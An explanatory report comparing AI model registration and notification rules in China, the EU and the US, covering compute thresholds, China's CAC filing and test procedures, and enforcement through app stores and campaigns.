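# Registering and notifying AI models: the rules in China, the European Union and the United States, and whether they catch undisclosed models

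## What it means to register or notify an AI model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer adjusts using a computer and training data until the resulting program does something useful. In most places a developer can do this without telling anyone, but a few laws now require disclosure. China requires companies to file the generative AI services they offer to the public, the European Union requires developers to report their largest models to the European Commission (its executive body), and New York is setting up a register of the companies that build the most advanced models. A 2023 US presidential order also required reports on very large training runs, until the next administration revoked it.

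Each of these is a registration duty, meaning a legal duty to enter a model, a service or a developer on an official record. The term is broad, and people who disagree about "registering AI" often have quite different state powers in mind.

### Registers, notices, licences and declarations

The lightest form of registration is a plain register. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares it with company registration. A company has to name an agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone with a grievance, including the government, knows whom to sue. The state gets a list of registrants and an address for each, but no right to stop what they do.

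A notification rule requires a developer to tell the regulator when a specified condition holds, such as a training run passing a set size. The developer can then carry on without waiting for an answer. The state learns about that particular model early and can apply further rules to it, such as safety testing.

Licensing is a different kind of power, because the activity stays illegal until the state approves it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) write in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a supervisor who can only impose fines acts after a developer has broken a rule, while a licensing authority decides beforehand. They add that a government could license either the company or the activity, and could require the licence at release, as with medicines, or during development, as US aviation rules do for experimental aircraft. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk AI. McKernon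 and colleagues leave licensing out of their proposed registry because they thought safety tests for models were still too immature to base approval on.

In practice, a filing requirement can work much like an approval requirement. China's filing procedure includes a security assessment before launch, and an official who can decline to accept a filing has something close to a veto.

Declaration comes from arms control, where the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties require a state or an operator to state formally which materials and facilities it holds. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site. The declaration has to be complete, so an omission is itself a breach. No AI law yet requires a developer to give a full account of the models it has trained.

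### What goes on the record, and when

A register can list companies, models or services, and what it lists determines what people can look up in it. A developer register has one entry per company, so a regulator knows whom to contact but not necessarily how many models the company has. A model registry has an entry for each model or model family. A service register, which is roughly what China keeps, lists what the public can use. One service may run on several models or change its model without changing its name.

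The difficulty with listing models, which seems the most informative option, is defining a single model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and McKernon and colleagues estimate that at least fifty now fit under the name. To address this, they borrow a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a manufacturer register medicines together if they share an active ingredient and differ only in dose.

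The timing of the duty also varies. American pesticide makers must register before they manufacture, and nuclear operators face review from the design stage. Entries in China's algorithm register, which predates its rules for generative AI, are due within ten days after publication. McKernon and colleagues recommend registration just before public release, when the information is accurate and the number of people who could misuse the model is about to rise sharply. They concede that a model could do harm earlier, through theft or through loss of control during testing.

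An earlier deadline costs accuracy. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's science service, set out what a developer knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training it has design concepts, an approximate parameter count and a sense of how much computing power it will have. Shortly before training it has a final configuration and has committed the machines. After training, typically two to six months later, it knows the exact figure, and by then a warning is too late to prevent anything. They would place the first notice at the point where the developer commits its machines. (Their table puts that point between a few days and two weeks before training, their summary at three to four weeks, which gives some idea of how little outsiders know about the laboratories' schedules.)

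A duty to notify that begins at release can miss important models. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a company may never intend to release a model widely, and may use it in-house to produce intellectual property that it sells in some other form. The developer of such a model may never have to notify anyone.

### What sets off the duty

Laws need a test for which models count, so that not every hobby project has to be registered. China's filing rules cover generative AI services aimed at the public. The great advantage of this test is that officials can see whether a service is publicly available.

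A revenue threshold tests the developer rather than the model. New York's law uses one alongside a threshold of 10^26 training operations, so that the heavier duties fall on companies that can afford lawyers. Revenue is recorded in a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger, and a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell would be below the revenue threshold.

Capability is what most regulators actually care about. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest class, the model with systemic risk, for models with "high-impact capabilities", and the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, quotes the definition: capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, among them the number of parameters and the size of the data set. The trouble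 is measurement. In 2024 McKernon and colleagues judged capability tests inadequate for deciding who must register, and they fell back on proxies: 10^26 operations of training, or 10^14 tokens of data, or 10^12 parameters in use at once, with a lower compute bar of 10^23 for models in fields such as biological weapons. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the proxy, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues defend the choice because a developer can estimate the figure before training, an outsider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with the cost of training, so the burden falls on the richest firms.

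The objection is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Erben and colleagues themselves concede that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a developer can improve performance after training by letting the model reason for longer or try many times. He gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass and perhaps 10^24 if it samples repeatedly. He offers no measurements for these figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that extra computation at the time of use can reduce the training needed. None of the EU, US and British thresholds he surveys count this extra computation.

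### Counting the operations

For the language models that dominate the field, the standard estimate is short:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4*N*. The total is about 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for all *D* tokens.

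Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of text:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.67 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{25}$$

That is the EU's line. With 400 billion parameters and 41.7 trillion tokens, the result is

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (4.17 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{26}$$

which is New York's. Going down instead, one billion parameters and the same 16.7 trillion tokens give 10^23, the figure above which a model that generates language, images or video will usually count as a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act at all, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

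The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. A more important correction applies to the many recent models that are "mixtures of experts", which switch on only part of the network for each token. For these, *N* has to mean the active parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time counts as a 100-billion-parameter model.

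A second way to calculate the number of operations is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1, each with a peak near 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation (20 to 60 is normal), a cluster like that passes 10^25 operations in about 18 days and 10^26 in roughly six months.

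The Commission accepts either method. The annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent (European Commission, 2025). This margin is generous near the threshold, because a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission also wants providers to include operations that 6*ND* does not count, such as those used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples.

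### How far the duty is independent of hardware

These duties bind whoever builds or offers the model, regardless of which chips the developer used or where they are. A company must give the same notice whether it trained the model in its own data centre, on rented machines or on chips smuggled past export controls, even if the regulator does not know where any of the chips are. Chip tracking, by contrast, is an attempt to infer the model from the hardware.

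So the duty does not depend on hardware. A FLOP threshold depends on it more, because someone has to count the operations, and that requires a machine that works in discrete arithmetic steps. The Commission's annex refers to "GPUs or other hardware units" (a GPU is the usual type of AI chip), but its machine-based formula uses the unit's peak performance in FLOP per second, so it cannot be applied to a machine without such a figure.

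Operations can be hard to count even on ordinary chips. Some experimental networks store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in 6*ND* might fall as low as 0.16. A run that scores 10^25 by the normal formula would then score about 2.6 × 10^23, far below the threshold. But they derive 0.16 from the ratio of the energy used by the two kinds of arithmetic, not from a count of operations. Under the Commission's annex, all operations count equally whatever their precision, so the same run would stay near the threshold.

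Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, make the problem harder. In a spiking network, a unit stays inactive until enough signals reach it, then sends a pulse. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that compute thresholds cannot be applied to such machines, because their makers report performance in synaptic operations per second, joules per answer or spikes per neuron, which have no one-to-one conversion into FLOP.

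The paper's main example does not quite support its argument. IBM's NorthPole chip ran a language model with about 73 times the energy efficiency of an H100. But the model was an ordinary transformer (the standard language-model design) with three billion parameters, and it needs about six billion operations per token on either chip. The threshold measures total operations, so the chip's energy efficiency does not affect it. The figures also cover the use of a finished model, not its training, and the paper treats FLOP as a speed, while the laws use it to mean a total.

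Training compute is hard to estimate for a true spiking network. The amount of work depends on how often the units fire, which depends on the data, so *N* times *D* no longer predicts it. Many chips that run these networks also learn by local rules, without a backward pass, and keep learning while in use. Kashif and colleagues are right that this removes the boundary between training and use, so nobody can say when "training compute" is complete.

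Operations are even harder to count on analogue machines. A grid of resistors can multiply a whole table of numbers by a list of inputs in a single step, as currents flow through it and add up. It is unclear whether that counts as a million operations, one, or none. A regulator could count the digital operations needed to get the same result, and for a grid like this 6*ND* would apply again. But this method gives no definite count for a circuit that moves continuously towards its answer, because the number of steps in a digital simulation depends on how finely the programmer divides time.

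This is a future gap. Kashif and colleagues describe neuromorphic manufacturing as still "juvenile", with small production runs. Controlling the chips themselves would not obviously close the gap either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such controls, does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical machines.

The other triggers don't have this problem because none of them depends on how the machine computes. Regulators can check whether a chatbot is open to the public, find revenue in the company's accounts, and test capability by scoring the model's answers to set tasks, whether the hardware computes with transistors or resistors. Legislators who want a law to keep working when hardware changes can keep its FLOP threshold and add one of these triggers, as the AI Act does by letting the Commission designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP.

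### Three questions for every regime

The regimes differ so much in vocabulary that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

The state may learn only a company's name and telephone number, or it may also learn the model's parameter count, training data, security arrangements and safety test results. McKernon and colleagues propose something closer to the longer list.

The duty is usually enforced with fines, which McKernon and colleagues would set as a percentage of annual turnover. They put more weight, however, on a rule that businesses may use only registered models, because an unregistered model would then lose its market without officials having to look for it. Anderljung and colleagues mention publishing the names of offenders, as financial supervisors do. Each of these measures works best on a developer with sales or a reputation to lose.

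Erben and colleagues distinguish a developer who reports a training run but understates its size from one who never reports the run. A regulator can look for understatement by comparing the parameter estimate with the machine estimate and asking why they differ. If the run was never reported, the regulator has no figures to compare and needs another source, such as a cloud company's customer records or an employee who discloses the run.

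In this report, an *unregistered* model is one that its developer was required to register but did not. An *undisclosed* model is one that the public does not know exists, whether or not any duty applies to it. A famous chatbot can therefore be unregistered, and a model that a laboratory runs only for its own staff can be undisclosed but legal if the law applies only once a model is released.

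## What developers file with Chinese regulators

China's filing system first covered the algorithms that choose what people see in a news feed. Officials later extended it to deepfakes and then to chatbots, mostly by referring back to the earlier rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, describes the register as a cornerstone of the country's AI governance.

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. As Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translate them in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, a provider has ten working days after launch to report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, or one of its provincial offices then has 30 working days to respond. If the documents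 are complete, the office must grant the filing and issue a number. The article that sets out this procedure does not let officials refuse a complete filing because they object to the algorithm.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in late 2022. Deep synthesis is the official term for AI that produces synthetic text, images, sound or video. Article 19 (in the translation held by the legal database CYRILLA) requires these services to go through the same filing procedure, along with companies that supply the technology to others. One company can be both a service provider and a supplier. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE model, which has one entry as a service provider for the consumer app and another as "technology support" for business customers.

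The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, text from the online archive AGORA) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The article largely repeated existing requirements, but in practice officials created a second, much tougher procedure alongside the existing one.

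### Which services have to file

All three sets of rules place the duty on services with "public opinion properties" or "the capacity for social mobilization". The definition comes from a 2018 regulation on security assessments, which Creemers (2018) translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, mini-apps and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to particular actions. The China Media Project, a research group, interpreted the aim as controlling anything that could set the public agenda or support collective action.

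Officials read this phrase broadly, so it may cover services that don't obviously fit it, such as a chatbot that helps with homework. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* (roughly, "How should companies understand algorithm filing?"), a Chinese law firm's guide by 王 and 杨, advises companies to assume that any service offering information to the public may qualify. Industry insiders gave Bit Wise examples suggesting that the phrase may even cover some products sold only to businesses.

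Whether a developer has to file depends on who can use its service, not on the model's size or training cost. A small company with a public image generator has to file. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a laboratory that trains a model with 10^26 operations and keeps it for its own researchers does not have to file.

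### Why one product can need two filings

Article 17 contains two duties, and each now has its own procedure. Applicants file algorithms through a CAC website. According to the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the applicant first registers itself, waits for approval, and then enters the algorithm and the products that use it. It uploads a signed commitment, a description of its algorithm security arrangements, a self-assessment and the text for publication. Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process told Bit Wise in 2024 that it was largely a formality.

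The generative AI filing developed from the security assessment. In the summer of 2023 some lawyers called it "security assessment 2.0", because officials were relying on a 2018 check for new technologies. The algorithm filing covers the method of generation and how the company manages it, while the generative AI filing covers the model itself, its training data and its answers. A public chatbot usually needs both, which lawyers call "double filing".

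The published rules do not set out this second procedure. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later", one lawyer told Bit Wise. Others complained that requirements changed from month to month. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies apply on their own initiative or wait for the CAC to ask.

### A generative AI filing, step by step

The Guangzhou government's guide gives the clearest official account of the filing steps, at least for Guangdong province. A company reports to the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form. It then assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts for officials.

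The company must file a form describing the service, how the algorithm works, the training data and the content moderation. It must attach a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also give officials access through its programming interface and through two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation switched on and one with it off. The second account is useful because many services put filters around a model, and an official who sees only the filtered service cannot tell whether acceptable answers are due to the model itself or to the filters.

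The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and submits again. If it is satisfied, it passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents a second time and does its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to start a new filing. One that passes receives a number, which the CAC publishes in a list that it updates from time to time. (Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models or only forward the papers. Guangdong's office evidently tests, and practice may differ elsewhere.)

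In *China's AI Landscape*, a ChinaTalk analysis of the public records, Qian estimates that registration usually takes two to five months from filing. By contrast, under the 2022 rule a company could launch first and expect a number within 30 working days of submitting complete papers.

Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reports lawyers' observation that many companies now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted there, writes that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangdong procedure fits Sheehan's account better, since officials there can send a company back to change its model. No company formally fails, but some may spend a long time revising and resubmitting. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a study of the older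 algorithm filing, the legal scholar 刘 (2025) argues that the law should treat filing as a factual act of administration, which would make it a record rather than a permission. The generative AI procedure has instead moved closer to a permission.

### The test questions and the pass rates

The test requirements now come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard builds on TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document written by the standards committee TC260. The translator's note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) singles out a clause in TC260-003 that requires developers to assess the supply chain of the hardware and software underlying a model.

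The 2025 standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medicine and finance. A developer must write its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.

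| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |
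| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10 per cent of the data for each type | At least 98 per cent acceptable |

The 90 per cent rule applies to the model's output before any filtering, which is presumably why officials want an account without moderation.

Because of the limit on refusals, a developer cannot train its model to decline anything political. The bank of questions that the model should answer has to include at least 20 each on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

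A developer must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and keep records of licences, contracts and consent for the data it uses.

The pass rate is an average over all the risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank were on separatism, a model that failed all 50 and nothing else would still score about 97.5 per cent and pass comfortably. Officials who tested the model themselves would probably notice, but no published document sets out what they ask.

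The standard is also less binding than its wording suggests. The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes it as recommended, and the appendix with the detailed test methods is "for reference". CSET doubts that the government can enforce the more stringent measures, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models. Still, the standard's introduction lists filing as one of its uses, and a company waiting for a filing number has little reason to treat the pass rates as optional. Several companies that have to meet the pass rates, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

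### The lighter route for applications

Many companies build products, such as tutoring apps or customer-service assistants, that send each question to another company's model and display the answer. If that model already has a filing, the product's maker can use application registration.

According to the Guangzhou government, a registration goes through the same offices in the same order as a filing, but the applicant doesn't have to submit a security assessment report. At the end, the company gets a "launch number" instead of a filing number. Officials have already tested the model, so they only need to check the application built around it.

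*What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from Sabio, a firm that sells help with these procedures, explains which applications can register and which need a full filing. An application that adds its own prompts to a filed model can usually register. One that looks up documents and feeds them to the model often can too, depending on its design and the provincial office. A company that changes the model's weights will generally need a full filing. An application that calls an overseas model with no Chinese filing generally cannot register, which gives developers a strong incentive to build on Chinese models. Sabio reports that by the end of June 2026, 598 applications had registered and 988 services had a full filing.

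### What officials receive and what the public can see

The public sees only a small part of what developers file. For a generative AI service, the public list shows little more than who filed what, where and when. The older algorithm register publishes a page for each algorithm. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the first batch of 30, which the CAC had released in August 2022, and found almost nothing of substance. The social network Weibo, for example, explained its list of trending searches with a formula anyone could have guessed, the sum of "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" multiplied by an interaction rate.

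Sheehan and Du then examined the register's user manual, which contained screenshots of the forms companies fill in. The forms required much more information than appears on the public pages. A company had to name every open-source and in-house data set used in training, give the source of each, and state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. It also had to upload a security self-assessment. The completed forms and the self-assessment are not made public.

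Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that registration gave the government access to the algorithms or their code, which some observers had assumed it did. Their evidence was incomplete, because the manual named further sections, on "Algorithm Strategy" and on risk prevention, but did not show them. The manual also describes the algorithm filing of 2022, not the generative AI filing. The latter adds live access to a working model, though the documents on Guangzhou's list do not include the model's code or weights.

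It is less clear how much officials could understand of what they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language. That was in the register's early days, and the CAC has since had several years and hundreds of model filings to learn from. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC passes the testing to outside agencies.

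Public entries are short, but they are informative in large numbers. Qian compiled more than 6,000 records through November 2025 from the lists for generative AI services and deep synthesis algorithms, building partly on earlier work by the consultancy Trivium China. She left out recommendation algorithms and sorted the generative AI records by whether the company had developed a model or was deploying an existing one.

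Private companies dominated both groups throughout. State-owned firms, universities and hospitals had become more active, but mostly with narrow products, such as a model for legal coordination between China and South-East Asian countries or assistants for bank customers. (In the earlier data set, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, state-affiliated bodies accounted for about 22 per cent of the tools and foreign companies for 0.5 per cent.) Five provinces accounted for over 80 per cent of the records. Qian concludes that the industry appears to be driven more by commercial competition than by central planning.

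The geographic distribution of filings needs to be interpreted with caution because local governments pay companies to file. Dozens of cities in the five provinces offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) per filing. That money may influence where companies file and whether they file marginal products at all. Subsidies also lead small developers to file when they might otherwise not have, which is useful to regulators even if it distorts the statistics.

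The records' main weakness for tracking the most capable models is that they list model families rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, "DeepSeek", from the first filing. The public list therefore omits almost everything the leading Chinese laboratories released in 2025. The CAC may know more, because the 2022 rules give a company ten working days to report changes to its filed information and the 2025 standard requires a new in-house assessment after important updates. But Qian found that only a few developers had refiled updated models under the deep synthesis rules, all in 2022 and 2023. The records also exclude internal systems, military research and services that Chinese companies run only abroad.

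### What protects trade secrets

A filing can contain information useful to competitors, especially the list of training data. The simplest protection is the separate public version, which the company writes itself, while the rest of the filing stays with the regulator.

Officials also have a duty of secrecy. Article 29 of the 2022 rules forbids anyone involved in assessments or inspections from disclosing, selling or illegally passing on the commercial secrets they learn. Article 19 of the Interim Measures applies the same duty to generative AI and extends it to state secrets. Article 19 covers the "relevant bodies and personnel" who take part in the work, so it should bind an outside testing agency as well as the CAC's own staff.

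The protection is weaker against the state itself. Both articles forbid only illegal disclosure, so one department could still lawfully share a filing with another. The penalty clauses in both sets of rules cover companies but not officials who leak, so a company whose secrets were leaked would have to rely on other laws. 刘 adds that the rules don't make clear how much companies must submit, which makes it hard for a company to know when it has submitted more than required.

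### Forbidden content or dangerous capability

Most of the evidence suggests that officials learn a lot from a filing about forbidden content and little about dangerous capabilities, such as designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The trigger for filing concerns public opinion. None of the standard's 31 risks mentions weapons, hacking or loss of control over an AI system, and the compulsory keywords cover only the political and discrimination risks. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected the official tests to centre on content security. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also identified information control as a central goal of all three sets of rules, though it worked from a draft of the third.

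The test measures whether a model gives bad answers, so a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses gets the same mark as one that doesn't know how. A test of dangerous capability has to measure what the model could do if someone got past its refusals. A high score in a Chinese filing is therefore decent evidence that a model avoids bad answers, but very weak evidence that it is harmless.

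There is a case for the other reading. The political risks include endangering national security, promoting terrorism and any other content that the law prohibits, and a developer or an official could put questions about weapons under any of these headings. The standard also requires developers to check models for hidden backdoors and watch for attacks on them. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires companies to explain their models and training data to inspectors and to give technical help. Above all, officials can delay a launch, and they get access to the model before the public does, with its outer filters off, a level of access that few governments have by law.

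Bit Wise suggests that this kind of licensing power might one day be used to govern the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan and Du thought that even a skeletal register would help the CAC find gaps in its knowledge and give it a basis for further demands, as happened with its early, clumsy controls on social media. Adding capability tests to the existing procedure would require new questions and people competent to judge the answers, but no new institution. The exemption in Article 2 would remain, so a laboratory could still run its most dangerous model in-house without opening a test account.

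## How China enforces filing through app stores and platforms

The CAC leaves much of the search for unfiled chatbots to the companies that distribute software, so a product without a filing number has trouble reaching users. It is hard to tell how well this works because, although the CAC regularly publishes the number of services that have filed, there is no count of all the services required to file.

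### The filing counts

The number of filed generative AI services has risen with every notice. It had reached 346 by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of 20 November on filings in September and October.

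| Date | Services with a full filing | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 of the filings and 330 of the registrations at the end of 2025 dated from that year. The other 302 filings and 105 registrations were older. The CAC evidently doesn't subtract services that have closed, because each total in 2026 equals the previous total plus the new entries.

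These figures don't measure compliance, which would require knowing how many services should have filed. Registered applications more than doubled between the end of 2025 and October 2026, but compliance would still have fallen if the number of applications that needed to register tripled. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months, a period in which 240 services completed a filing and 163 applications registered. Most of those companies probably have nothing to file, since many will never launch a public product, but nobody has published an estimate of how many need to file.

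It isn't clear what one entry represents. The totals match neither the number of models developed nor the number of companies in the industry, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Local governments also have reasons to want a high count, whatever it measures. Besides the subsidies some cities pay, a high count brings prestige. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's 200-odd filed models as an industrial achievement.

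Coverage is probably much better when measured by use. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by mid-2026, and the filed services include very popular ones such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The unfiled products are likely to be small and numerous.

### Where the number appears and who checks it

The CAC's notices require an application already on the market to state which filed or registered service it uses, giving the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Anyone, including a competitor with a motive to complain, can then look up the number in the official lists.

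Article 13 of China's 2022 deep synthesis rules requires app stores and other distribution platforms to review apps before listing them, and to verify the security assessment and filing of any app that generates synthetic content. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. Article 13 is older than the separate generative AI filing, so it presumably referred at first to the algorithm number. The labelling rules in force since September 2025 close a gap by requiring stores to ask each developer whether its app generates content with AI.

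Stores seem to have applied this duty unevenly. In July 2026 the CAC praised Huawei for adding a dedicated review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The deep synthesis rules had been in force for three and a half years by then, and the CAC would hardly have singled out Huawei if every store had been checking carefully since 2023.

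Many developers also misunderstand the duty. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* (roughly, "Has your company filed its AI?") describes a company that had added a filed model to its product through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. The company assumed that the model's filing covered its own app. Local officials disagreed and told it to complete the procedure. (The article names neither the company nor the date.)

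A filing number on a product page shows that somebody filed a model, but the store can't see which model the app's server calls when a user types a question. A developer could display a well-known model's number and send the questions to an unfiled one, or switch models after the review. Mondaq's lawyers advise companies to keep records of the supplier's name, the exact model and version, the filing details and the contract, and not to rely on a salesman's word that a model has a filing. An official with the power to demand documents could use those records, but a store reviewer usually has only the app and whatever the developer submitted with it.

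The legal penalties for a missing filing are mild. The Interim Measures provide for warnings, correction orders and, in serious cases, service suspension. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, cites fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) under the algorithm rules for a company that hides how its recommendations work and won't correct the problem. Removal from the app stores would cost a company with any real revenue far more.

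### Removals and campaigns

The best-known removal of AI apps took place before the generative AI filing system was running. At the start of August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its mainland Chinese store, more than a hundred by press counts. The developer of one of them, OpenCat, published Apple's notice. In it, Apple wrote that the app was associated with ChatGPT, which lacked the permits to operate in China, and referred to a licence from the industry ministry, not to a CAC filing.

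In that episode, Apple removed a whole class of apps in a few days, and officials did not have to trace or fine any developers. Apple has since had to file for its own product. A November 2026 headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports a completed filing that extends Apple Intelligence, its built-in AI service, to tablets and laptops.

Local CAC offices enforce the filing rules against websites, which can reach users without an app store. According to Mondaq's review of 2025, the Chongqing office summoned the operators of two sites, Lingxiang Zhiwen AI (灵象智问AI) and 重庆哨兵拓展迷, in July 2024. Both had offered generative AI to the public without a security assessment or a model filing, and the office ordered them to stop. The review mentions no fine.

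Since 2025 most enforcement has come in national campaigns. On 30 April 2025 the CAC launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI (Wininger, *China Launches Special Campaign*). The first phase covered unfiled models, face-swapping tools, missing labels and poor control of training data, and the second covered uses of AI such as spreading rumours. By late June the CAC had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, nearly 3,700 accounts and 960,000 pieces of content, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

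As part of that campaign, Shanghai's regulator directed 15 platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, to remove unfiled AI products and the advertisements and tutorials that promoted them. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 agents, meaning AI assistants set up to do particular tasks, had been removed by mid-June. If the city and national figures are comparable, Shanghai accounted for about 85 per cent of the content deleted nationally and more than three-quarters of the AI products. That is possible, because several of these platforms are based there. It would also mean that most of the 3,500 "products" in the national figure were agents, and few were models or standalone apps.

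The CAC launched a four-month campaign on AI applications on 30 April 2026 and opened a page for public complaints. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for the first phase, starting with failure to file or register a model and ending with poor safety management of open-source models. In Beijing, the campaign combined platforms' own checks with patrols, technical screening and tips. Guangdong added on-site supervision and summonses.

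By 6 July the CAC said it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, four times the figure for the same phase in 2025. The total is nearly nine times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by the end of June. The CAC did not break it down by violation, and some of the products may well have had a filing, so it does not show how many were unfiled. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes all 14,000 as removed, but the Chinese statement uses a looser word, *chuzhi*, which means "dealt with" and could include an order to fix something.

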